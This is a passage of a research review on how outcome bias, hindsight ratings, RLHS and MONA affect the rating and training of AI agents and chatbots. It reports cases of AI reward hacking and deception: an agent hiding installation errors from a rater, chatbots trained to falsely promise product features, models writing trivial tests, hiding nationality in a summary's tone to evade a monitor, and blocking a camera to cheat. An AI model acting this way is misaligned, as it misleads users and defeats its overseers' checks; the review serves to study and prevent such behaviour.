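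The belief-adjustment model predicts a large order effect when a reliable system makes one serious mistake. Suppose a reviewer starts at 0.5 and sees thirteen good results with a strength of 0.1 each and one bad result with a strength of 0.6. The final rating is 0.80 if the bad result comes first and 0.35 if it comes last.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people check an AI system's labels for 14 images while imagining that they were military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. The system mislabelled one image or none. The mistake was always a false alarm, which other people had rated beforehand as severe or minor. It came first, last or at a random point. Participants learned the correct answer after each image, and at the end they rated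 their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

| Type of mistake | Mistake first | Mistake at a random point | Mistake last | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A severe mistake lowered trust, most of all when it came last. One participant wrote of the system, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A minor mistake made almost no difference to trust, whenever it came, which fits the model's prediction that weak evidence produces little order effect.

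The effect of timing is less certain than the effect of making a severe mistake at all. In the key comparison, the averages for a severe mistake at the start and the same mistake at the end differ by 0.26 points. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about zero to about 0.5. The two groups in the last column differ by 0.14 even though neither saw a mistake, which shows how much such averages can vary by chance. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who saw no mistake, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors also weakened (p = 0.08).

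Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting. Each of these differences was between a group that saw a severe mistake at the end and a group that saw a minor mistake or none. None was between groups that saw a severe mistake at different points. In the social media setting, some participants described forgiving an early mistake once the system got the rest right. The last image may also have influenced people less because they gave only one trust rating, after seeing all 14 images.

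Interim reviews are difficult in practice because the reviewer often doesn't choose when to stop. A developer who checks on a run because an alarm has just gone off will always see the failure last, while one who checks at five o'clock every day will see it last only some of the time.

### Two advisers and one final score

In the cases above, people knew which team or system had produced each result. When a run is long or several agents work together, a reviewer who sees a bad result must also work out which choice caused it. Engineers face the same problem, called credit assignment, when they train an agent on final results.

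Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people handle delayed feedback in a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had to protect one carrier while attacking another. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another, OffenseAI, recommended how many to send to attack. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to each region. At the end, the player saw a final score based on the damage to the two carriers, with negative scores shown as zero.

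Players could learn very little about any one decision from the final score. A full game involves fourteen numbers, two for each of the seven decisions, and produces one final score. Each player played six test games, and six scores are too few to work out the effects of fourteen numbers, even if each number simply added to or subtracted from the score. Players had to rely on what they saw during the game, which included a running score for each side.

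Parakh and Feigh analysed the games of 26 people. They labelled each game by how cautious the player was, from using most aircraft to attack to keeping most back for defence, and by when the player deployed the aircraft. Then they compared each game with the next.

Players made larger changes after bad scores than after good ones. Those who had taken the most risks often switched strategy after a score of zero, while those who had played most defensively mostly kept theirs. Players were more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not statistically significant under a looser definition of winning and losing.

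Some players had divided their aircraft fairly evenly between attack and defence. After a bad score, those who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even when they left their defence unchanged. OffenseAI had advised attacking early, so these players were in effect moving away from its advice.

Across the games in the experiment, however, the timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack did. Scores were highest when players sent defenders late and a few at a time, but DefenseAI recommended sending several at once as soon as enemy aircraft arrived. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed their failures on the wrong part of the game, and often on the wrong adviser. They suggest that players may have thought they were losing because they had too little defence, and so held aircraft back from the attack.

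The game shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose one agent plans the customer merge, another runs it, and the billing job fails because the first agent left billing out of the plan. The developer may instead tell the second agent to run its commands more slowly, since that is the most obvious thing to change.

However, the evidence that players blamed OffenseAI is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players changed. A player could have known that DefenseAI's advice was poor and still delayed the attack because that seemed easier to get right. After each game, Parakh and Feigh also asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given completely wrong advice, but did not analyse the answers.

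Their account of the real cause has limits too. They identified the best strategy from the scores people happened to get, not from a proof or an experiment that changed one decision at a time. Their standard for when players should have followed or overruled the two AI systems was the advice those systems gave when playing without a human. Once a player departed from that sequence of play, the game and the advice changed, so many players never faced the choices the standard assumed.

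The games came in a fixed order of difficulty, which further complicates the comparison because a bad score in a hard game was usually followed by an easier game. Players could see how many enemy aircraft they faced, and some may have changed strategy to suit the new game. The counts behind the finding about attack timing are also small, with fitted averages all below 10.

Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the others. Scores were generally better in the easy games, so someone who judged the advisers by final scores alone would have tended to prefer the worse ones.

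Players might do better in a slower game, or after more than six attempts. A developer reviewing a log can stop and reread it, while these players had half a minute for each decision. But the game had only two advisers and seven decisions, far fewer than a long agent run would involve. Parakh and Feigh recommend displays that show how much each decision contributed to the result. That would help if the system could work out the contributions correctly, which is the problem the players had.

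### Rating an agent by one's own results

In the naval game, the final result depended on both the player's choices and the advice. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) examines whether people hold an agent responsible for the results of their own decisions. It reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to wear protective gear, which took time to put on. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game.

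The researchers had scripted which of the robot's recommendations would be right. People who worked with the same version of the robot therefore got different results only because they followed different recommendations. Afterwards they rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. One of the benevolence statements was "The robot is concerned about my welfare."

People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after Gurney and colleagues controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person followed its advice. In the first experiment, where 199 people made 24 choices each, each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher. In the second, where 159 people made 45 choices each, the difference was 0.100 points, so someone who got 35 choices right would be expected to rate the robot about one point higher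 than someone who got 25 right.

The findings for the other two traits, integrity and ability, were mixed. Better results were associated with higher integrity ratings in the first experiment but not in the second. For ability, there was no reliable link in the first experiment, where only 78 people gave usable answers. There was a positive link in the second, but adding people's own choices to the analysis did not clearly improve its predictions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a developer usually cares more about whether an agent is competent than whether it seems kind.

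Nobody randomly assigned people to make good or bad choices, so the link may have another explanation. Someone who saw the robot as well-meaning might have paid closer attention to its messages and therefore made better choices. Gurney and colleagues think people's feelings about the result may have affected their ratings, or that people found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. They propose an experiment that would give everyone similar results and vary only their mood. Their data also come from only one kind of simulated mission.

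If the pattern carries over, it would affect anyone who both directs an agent and rates it. Suppose the coding agent warns that the customer table may feed other jobs, and the developer tells it to go ahead anyway. When the billing job fails, the developer may mark the agent down as careless, even though its correct warning is in the log. A colleague who took no part in the decision would have less reason to blame the agent, but would still know the job had failed.

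## Ratings given before and after the consequences appear: training with simulated hindsight

Outcome bias can't affect a reviewer who rates a step before anyone knows its results. But that reviewer has to predict the results, often with little information beyond the AI system's own account of its work. If a developer trains the system on these ratings, the system can get higher ratings by making reviewers expect good results, whether or not the results are good.

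Developers of chatbots widely use ratings of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. Researchers often assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

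P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are how good the answers are and β is how consistently the rater picks the better one. In practice, raters can only go by how good the answers seem.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive ideas. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful", according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI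 admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The update changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### An error message the rater never sees

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs software and a rater judges the work from a log. The agent can run the installation with an extra instruction that discards error messages. Then neither a failed installation nor one the agent never attempted leaves anything in the log, so the rater has to guess which happened.

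Some invented scores show how this can go wrong. Suppose a working installation scores 2, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −1, and a hidden failure −3. Attempts succeed half the time, and a rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a chance p that the agent hid a failure.

Errors visible: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

Errors hidden, as rated: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3p) = 1 − 1.5p

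Errors hidden, in fact: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

Hiding errors earns a better rating when p is below one third. A trusting rater would therefore train the agent to do something worse than not attempting the installation.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to make a better impression, such as by filling the log with details the user would rather not see. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if RLHF favours behaviour that isn't the best, it must involve at least one of these two faults. In another of their examples, the agent learns to "hide bad luck" by concealing bad results it couldn't have prevented.

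A log is complete only if the agent can't choose what goes into it, which limits how much a log can help a reviewer. Lang and colleagues left out a further problem, in which the AI system itself tells people how things turned out. Their example is a system that manages someone's investments and says they are growing when they aren't.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

A rater who has seen everything so far can still be wrong about what will happen next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this problem called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the paper's main test, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products, such as televisions, and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer can see at most the prices.

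The customer asks the chatbot some questions, then buys one of the televisions or none. An AI model called a world model simulates the consequence, so the customer finds out whether the television really has 8K resolution before judging the chatbot. In training, each customer visits two shops and says which gave better service. The rest of the process is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of rating with formulas that, in simplified notation, are

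Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ W(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Each sum is over all possible states s. U(s, z) is how well things turn out for the customer if s is true, and it depends on z because the conversation affects what the customer buys.

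The formulas differ only in their probabilities. The first uses the customer's beliefs, b(s | z), which the chatbot can change. The second uses W(s), which comes from the world model and doesn't need the conversation as input.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1 to the customer, buying any other television is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has only one television, its resolution isn't listed, and there is a 30% chance that it is 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot promises 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure of it and buys the television, expecting 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. But the purchase is worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average. Foresight ratings would therefore reward the promise, while hindsight ratings would reward the honest answer.

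Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model helps, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. But a chatbot could still learn which products the world model overrates and steer customers towards them. Similarly, if a simulator never showed merged customer records affecting billing, when in reality they can, an agent trained with it would learn not to bother checking the billing job. Some researchers worry enough about such exploits to prefer the opposite policy of rewarding an agent for steps that a reviewer approves of in advance.

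The simulation also has to stop somewhere. If it covers N periods after the conversation, Liang and colleagues show that the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in one period, and γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 periods and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible 10. But when a single late failure can do enormous damage, r_min is very low and the guarantee is weak. A simulation of the merge that stops at eleven in the evening says nothing about a billing job that runs at midnight.

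### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the consequences. The measure of success, true utility, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's need. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so if a customer paid $1,860 for a television when a $1,438 one would have met the need, the true utility was 0.77.

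The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are two common training methods. In PPO, the chatbot keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, while DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
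| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings left the simulated customers very satisfied, but at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their need. This follows from the true utility of −0.71, since only an unsuitable purchase can score below 0. Training on hindsight ratings gave much better results, even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the consequences.

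When the test was repeated with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses, training on immediate ratings again made customers happier at the time but reduced true utility, while training on hindsight ratings increased it. Training on the shopping task also affected other abilities. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 in accuracy, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

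In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B about the cheapest product in each shop, before and after training on immediate ratings. Before training, it claimed the product had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where the information was missing and 11.8% of cases where the product lacked the feature. After training, the figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%.

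The model's claims about the products had diverged from its beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. It therefore didn't seem to have become confused about the products. True but misleading statements, which a rater checking each statement for accuracy would miss, also became more harmful, with the associated loss of utility rising from 0.49 to 0.89.

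### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS). Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and received answers the chatbot had written beforehand. They decided whether to buy, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their need. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

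| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings did not reliably distinguish the chatbots. With 100 people in each group, the difference of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.23. After the results came in, RLHS was rated more than one point higher. The average and spread of the true utility scores imply that at least nearly half of the RLHF group bought something unsuitable.

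Among people who used the RLHS chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get better results. The RLHF group showed no reliable link between ratings and results. People's first impressions seem to have been more informative when the chatbot wasn't misleading them.

This is strong evidence that early verdicts can mislead, and that training on them can make the problem worse. But it comes from short conversations with chatbots, using models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than those that run today's agents. It also doesn't show that verdicts given after the outcome are generally fairer.

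### A test with little luck in it

The hindsight ratings worked well because the outcome usually showed whether the chatbot's statements were true. The chatbot had information about the products' features that the customer lacked, which Baron and Hershey call Actor Information. A customer who discovers that a promised 8K television isn't 8K has good reason to lower the rating. In the bypass experiment, by contrast, readers already knew the risk and still rated the physician lower when the patient died.

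Luck could have played a part in the shopping task when a feature was unlisted, but Liang and colleagues didn't test its effect on the ratings. They could have tested it by having a chatbot honestly recommend a reliable television that then arrived broken. A customer with outcome bias would rate this good advice lower because the television was broken.

Luck may matter less in training than in judging a single case. The hindsight value is an average over all possible outcomes, so good and bad luck should largely cancel out across thousands of ratings. This works only if raters respond in proportion to how good or bad the results are. If they punish every visible failure severely, more ratings won't help, and the system will learn to avoid sensible risks. A simulator could show raters several possible results of the same choice, which would make the role of luck easier to see.

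Hindsight also usually shows the outcome of only the option someone chose. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a good product never found out.

Liang and colleagues report a related failure. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wanted the cheapest one. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had adjustable racks. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. Likewise, a developer who sees that a merge worked doesn't learn whether a safer method would have worked just as well.

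The simulated raters are another weak point. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the AI rater agreed with the majority every time. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict the choices of individual buyers and found that it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

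Simulated people may also react unrealistically to new information. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students with a misconception tended to drop it as soon as they received feedback, even when the feedback addressed a different one. An AI model playing a misled customer might similarly change its mind more readily than a real customer would.

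### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared early and late verdicts using real consequences. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a research idea about language models, written by either an expert or an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. One group of reviewers had rated the proposals from 1 to 10, and a different group rated the finished projects on the same scale. Neither group knew where the ideas came from.

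| Quality | AI idea, before | AI idea, after | Human idea, before | Human idea, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the AI system's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards. The human ideas ended with higher scores, although with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly.

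Early reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Later reviewers could see whether the method had worked, and also noticed problems already visible in the proposal, such as high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers carrying out the ideas had replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones, but leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusion.

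The drop in effectiveness ratings is a fair correction, since effectiveness is about results. The drop in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised similar earlier work once they read a full paper, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. The study can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that developers should be careful about approving an agent's plan just because it reads well.

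### When an agent learns from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance result can distort later decisions, a question RLHS largely left out. Some agents write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next. In the experiment, a scripted agent chose between two tools for a routine task such as sending invoices. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki decided whether each run succeeded or failed, so the result was not evidence of how good the choice was.

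An AI model wrote a lesson from the last run of a tool. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the result of that run and the tools' full record, and chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure switched to the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that knew about the failure but read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson switched 0.4% of the time.

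If the tools succeed 87% and 60% of the time, switching this often would cause about three extra failures for every 100 runs that follow. The experiment tested only one lesson, read once, so the harm could be larger if bad lessons accumulate, or smaller if later results correct them.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because a recent failure might be a sign of a continuing fault if the record didn't say whether failures were independent. The effect was about 18 percentage points in that case, and still about 4 points when the record said that failures were independent. A lucky success by the worse tool had almost no effect.

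Six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly let the bad luck affect their next choice. The effect was small or absent in the other five, all Claude or GPT models. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced switching to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the models to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. The standard instructions had asked for recovery procedures after a failure, which may have encouraged models to recommend unnecessary changes.

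These models were learning from their own runs rather than rating another system. But Nakayashiki also cites a replication by Almeida and colleagues (2024) in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. If AI raters have the same weakness, using them instead of people in RLHS could increase the effects of luck.

### Simulating the results of a whole run

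To try hindsight simulation on the customer merge, a developer could let the agent work on a copy of the company's systems, move the clock past midnight and see whether the billing job runs. The reviewer would then see the results and rate the run before any customer was harmed. This would work only if the copy included the billing job, and a developer who didn't know that the job depends on the customer table might leave it out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

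The source of the results also matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that evaluators should use signals recorded in external systems instead of an agent's account of its work. For the merge, that would mean checking the billing system's records, which would also address the problem that Lang and colleagues left out. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) uses an AI model to simulate the results of an agent's actions, but the model must follow prewritten rules and can't see the scoring criteria. This limits its ability to produce falsely favorable results, though someone still has to write the right rules.

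Other researchers use simulated consequences to improve a decision before anyone makes it. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a test based on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which a model advised a company on a workaround for emissions tests. The model first missed the risks, but after a simulation of the consequences, it warned of legal and reputational damage. The researchers removed names and dates so that the model wouldn't recall the real case, but it may have recognised the famous case anyway.

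An agent can also run the simulation itself. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that looking a few steps ahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, while the compute needed to search further grows exponentially. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could choose at each step whether to simulate an action or carry it out, but they did not use the simulation well. For now, a developer who wants simulated results to inform a verdict probably has to require the simulation, since an agent may not run it when it matters.

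## Rewarding each step on approval instead of results: process supervision and MONA

RLHS delays each rating until a simulated result is in. The opposite policy rewards each step for how good it looks when the agent takes it and keeps later results out of the reward. One argument for this policy is that it assigns credit more precisely. The simplest training on results gives every step of a run the run's final score, so when a merge fails, the backup is penalized as much as the faulty command. The other argument is that an agent rewarded for results may learn to fake them through a series of steps that each look harmless.

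### Marking the working as well as the answer

Researchers first compared outcome supervision and process supervision on mathematics problems. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of its reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained some models on whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer, and others on solutions people had written. Each model then produced 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Two people checked the reasoning behind a sample of the right answers.

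| Trained on | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

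The models trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right, but more of their correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because the two checkers often disagreed. One of those figures, 12.4%, would be 2.1% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

The reward model trained only on final answers still learned something about reasoning. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the problems they used.

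*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

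### What the labellers could see

These labellers judged steps with hindsight, even though a step label sounds like an early verdict. Uesato and colleagues showed theirs a correct worked solution beside the model's and asked them to find the model's first major mistake. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. In the main phase of that project, only about 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, so a labeller could expect to find a mistake somewhere and might have been quicker to condemn an odd but valid step. Neither study compared labels from people who knew the answer with labels from people who didn't.

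This probably matters less in mathematics than it would for a database merge, because a valid line of algebra stays valid whatever the model writes next, and luck plays almost no part.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human labels on the steps of 1,000 agent runs, in tasks such as web research and customer service. The labelling instructions make some allowance for luck. For example, a valid web address that returns an error counts as neutral, not as a mistake. But for these harder tasks, the labellers also had official solutions and labels suggested by three AI models.

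Depending on the type of task, the labellers marked 32% to 65% of the steps in failed runs as wrong, and 4% to 14% of those in successful runs. Giving every step the run's final score would therefore mislabel many steps, especially in failed runs. The exact shares depend on a rule that any step that depends on an earlier mistake is also wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

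### How MONA works

Even genuine step-by-step ratings don't keep later results out of training. Developers usually train an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards, so training can reinforce a step that earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposed a way to prevent this.

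The agent takes a step. An overseer, who may be a person or an AI model, forecasts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. Training then makes the step more or less likely according to this approval and any reward the step earned immediately. The agent goes on to the next step, and whatever happens there never changes the score of the first. In simplified notation, the two kinds of training score step i as

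Ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, γ again sets how much later rewards count, and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval. The optimization is myopic (short-sighted) because it ignores later rewards, while the approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers the later consequences of the agent's actions.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by taking two or more steps that only work together. Even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, an agent trained with MONA gains nothing from preparing it unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

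### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training under the same supervision. In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned a reward for each test it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. For a sorting problem, the model tested the same already sorted list ten times, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

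That result depended partly on the rater. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, Lindner says the AI rater probably also favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. A rater that judged only correctness would have scored trivial and thorough tests equally, and training would not have pushed the model away from trivial ones. The model could also cheat within the second step by writing code that listed the expected answers. MONA does not address this, so the researchers relied on a penalty for long code.

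The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the decision scored as correct, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

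With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit by learning to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than those of identical Welsh applicants, then using that tone to make its decisions. An AI monitor looking for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. It missed out on as much as 0.6 points of measured reward, all of which depended on information the designers wanted it to ignore.

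The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, so the monitor's reward had little influence on what the model learned.

The third was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original researchers' released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

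MONA didn't reduce the agent's performance here, but its overseer was ideal because the researchers had calculated the approval scores from a strategy that already played the game properly. When they added a lot of random error to the scores, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do well, though it could still do so without cheating.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple models trained on examples to predict good behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that fails this often has few chances to cheat. This small pilot does not show whether longer training would bring back competence, cheating or both.

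MONA may reduce performance more when the best strategy is one that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have struggled to learn it. Filan is less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner thinks an agent might still have learned the move if a team of experts had debated it before scoring it. People can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised. In January 2025, the MONA researchers advised against using the method on then-current systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

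### When forecasts go wrong

Some sources of approval still depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with approval based on the outcome when an unchanging copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision.

The MONA paper therefore ranks sources of approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. The next safest is an overseer who judges the step's usefulness assuming that the agent will carry on, which the paper describes as probably the best choice in many cases. A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without understanding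 it. Watching the agent finish the task in a simulator ranks near the bottom because it gives up most of MONA's protection.

Filan raises a related objection, that an overseer might reward a trick if they can tell that the plan will produce good numbers but not why. An overseer who doesn't foresee the good numbers won't reward the trick, and neither will one who foresees them and sees how the agent gets them. Lindner thinks the risky case is unlikely when a person simply thinks a plan through, but accepts that it could arise with a prediction market.

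MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step. The shop chatbot that promised an 8K television did this, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent it. They cite RLHS as a remedy for this kind of flattery, but argue that future systems far more capable than people would be safer with approval in advance and better tools for judging single steps.

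Which policy is safer depends largely on what the agent can influence. Suppose the coding agent writes its own check on the customer merge. A thorough check finds faults that the agent can then repair, so 95% of merges work, compared with 80% under a weak check that passes everything. The reviewer's scores below are invented.

| Source of the reward | Thorough check | Weak check | Weak check, persuasively described |
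|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own check | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A reviewer, before the merge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The billing system's records, afterwards | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the agent's own check determines its reward, training favours a weak check. Basing the reward on a reviewer's approval corrects this until the agent learns to describe a weak check persuasively. A reward based on the billing records favours a thorough check throughout training, provided that the agent can't alter the records.

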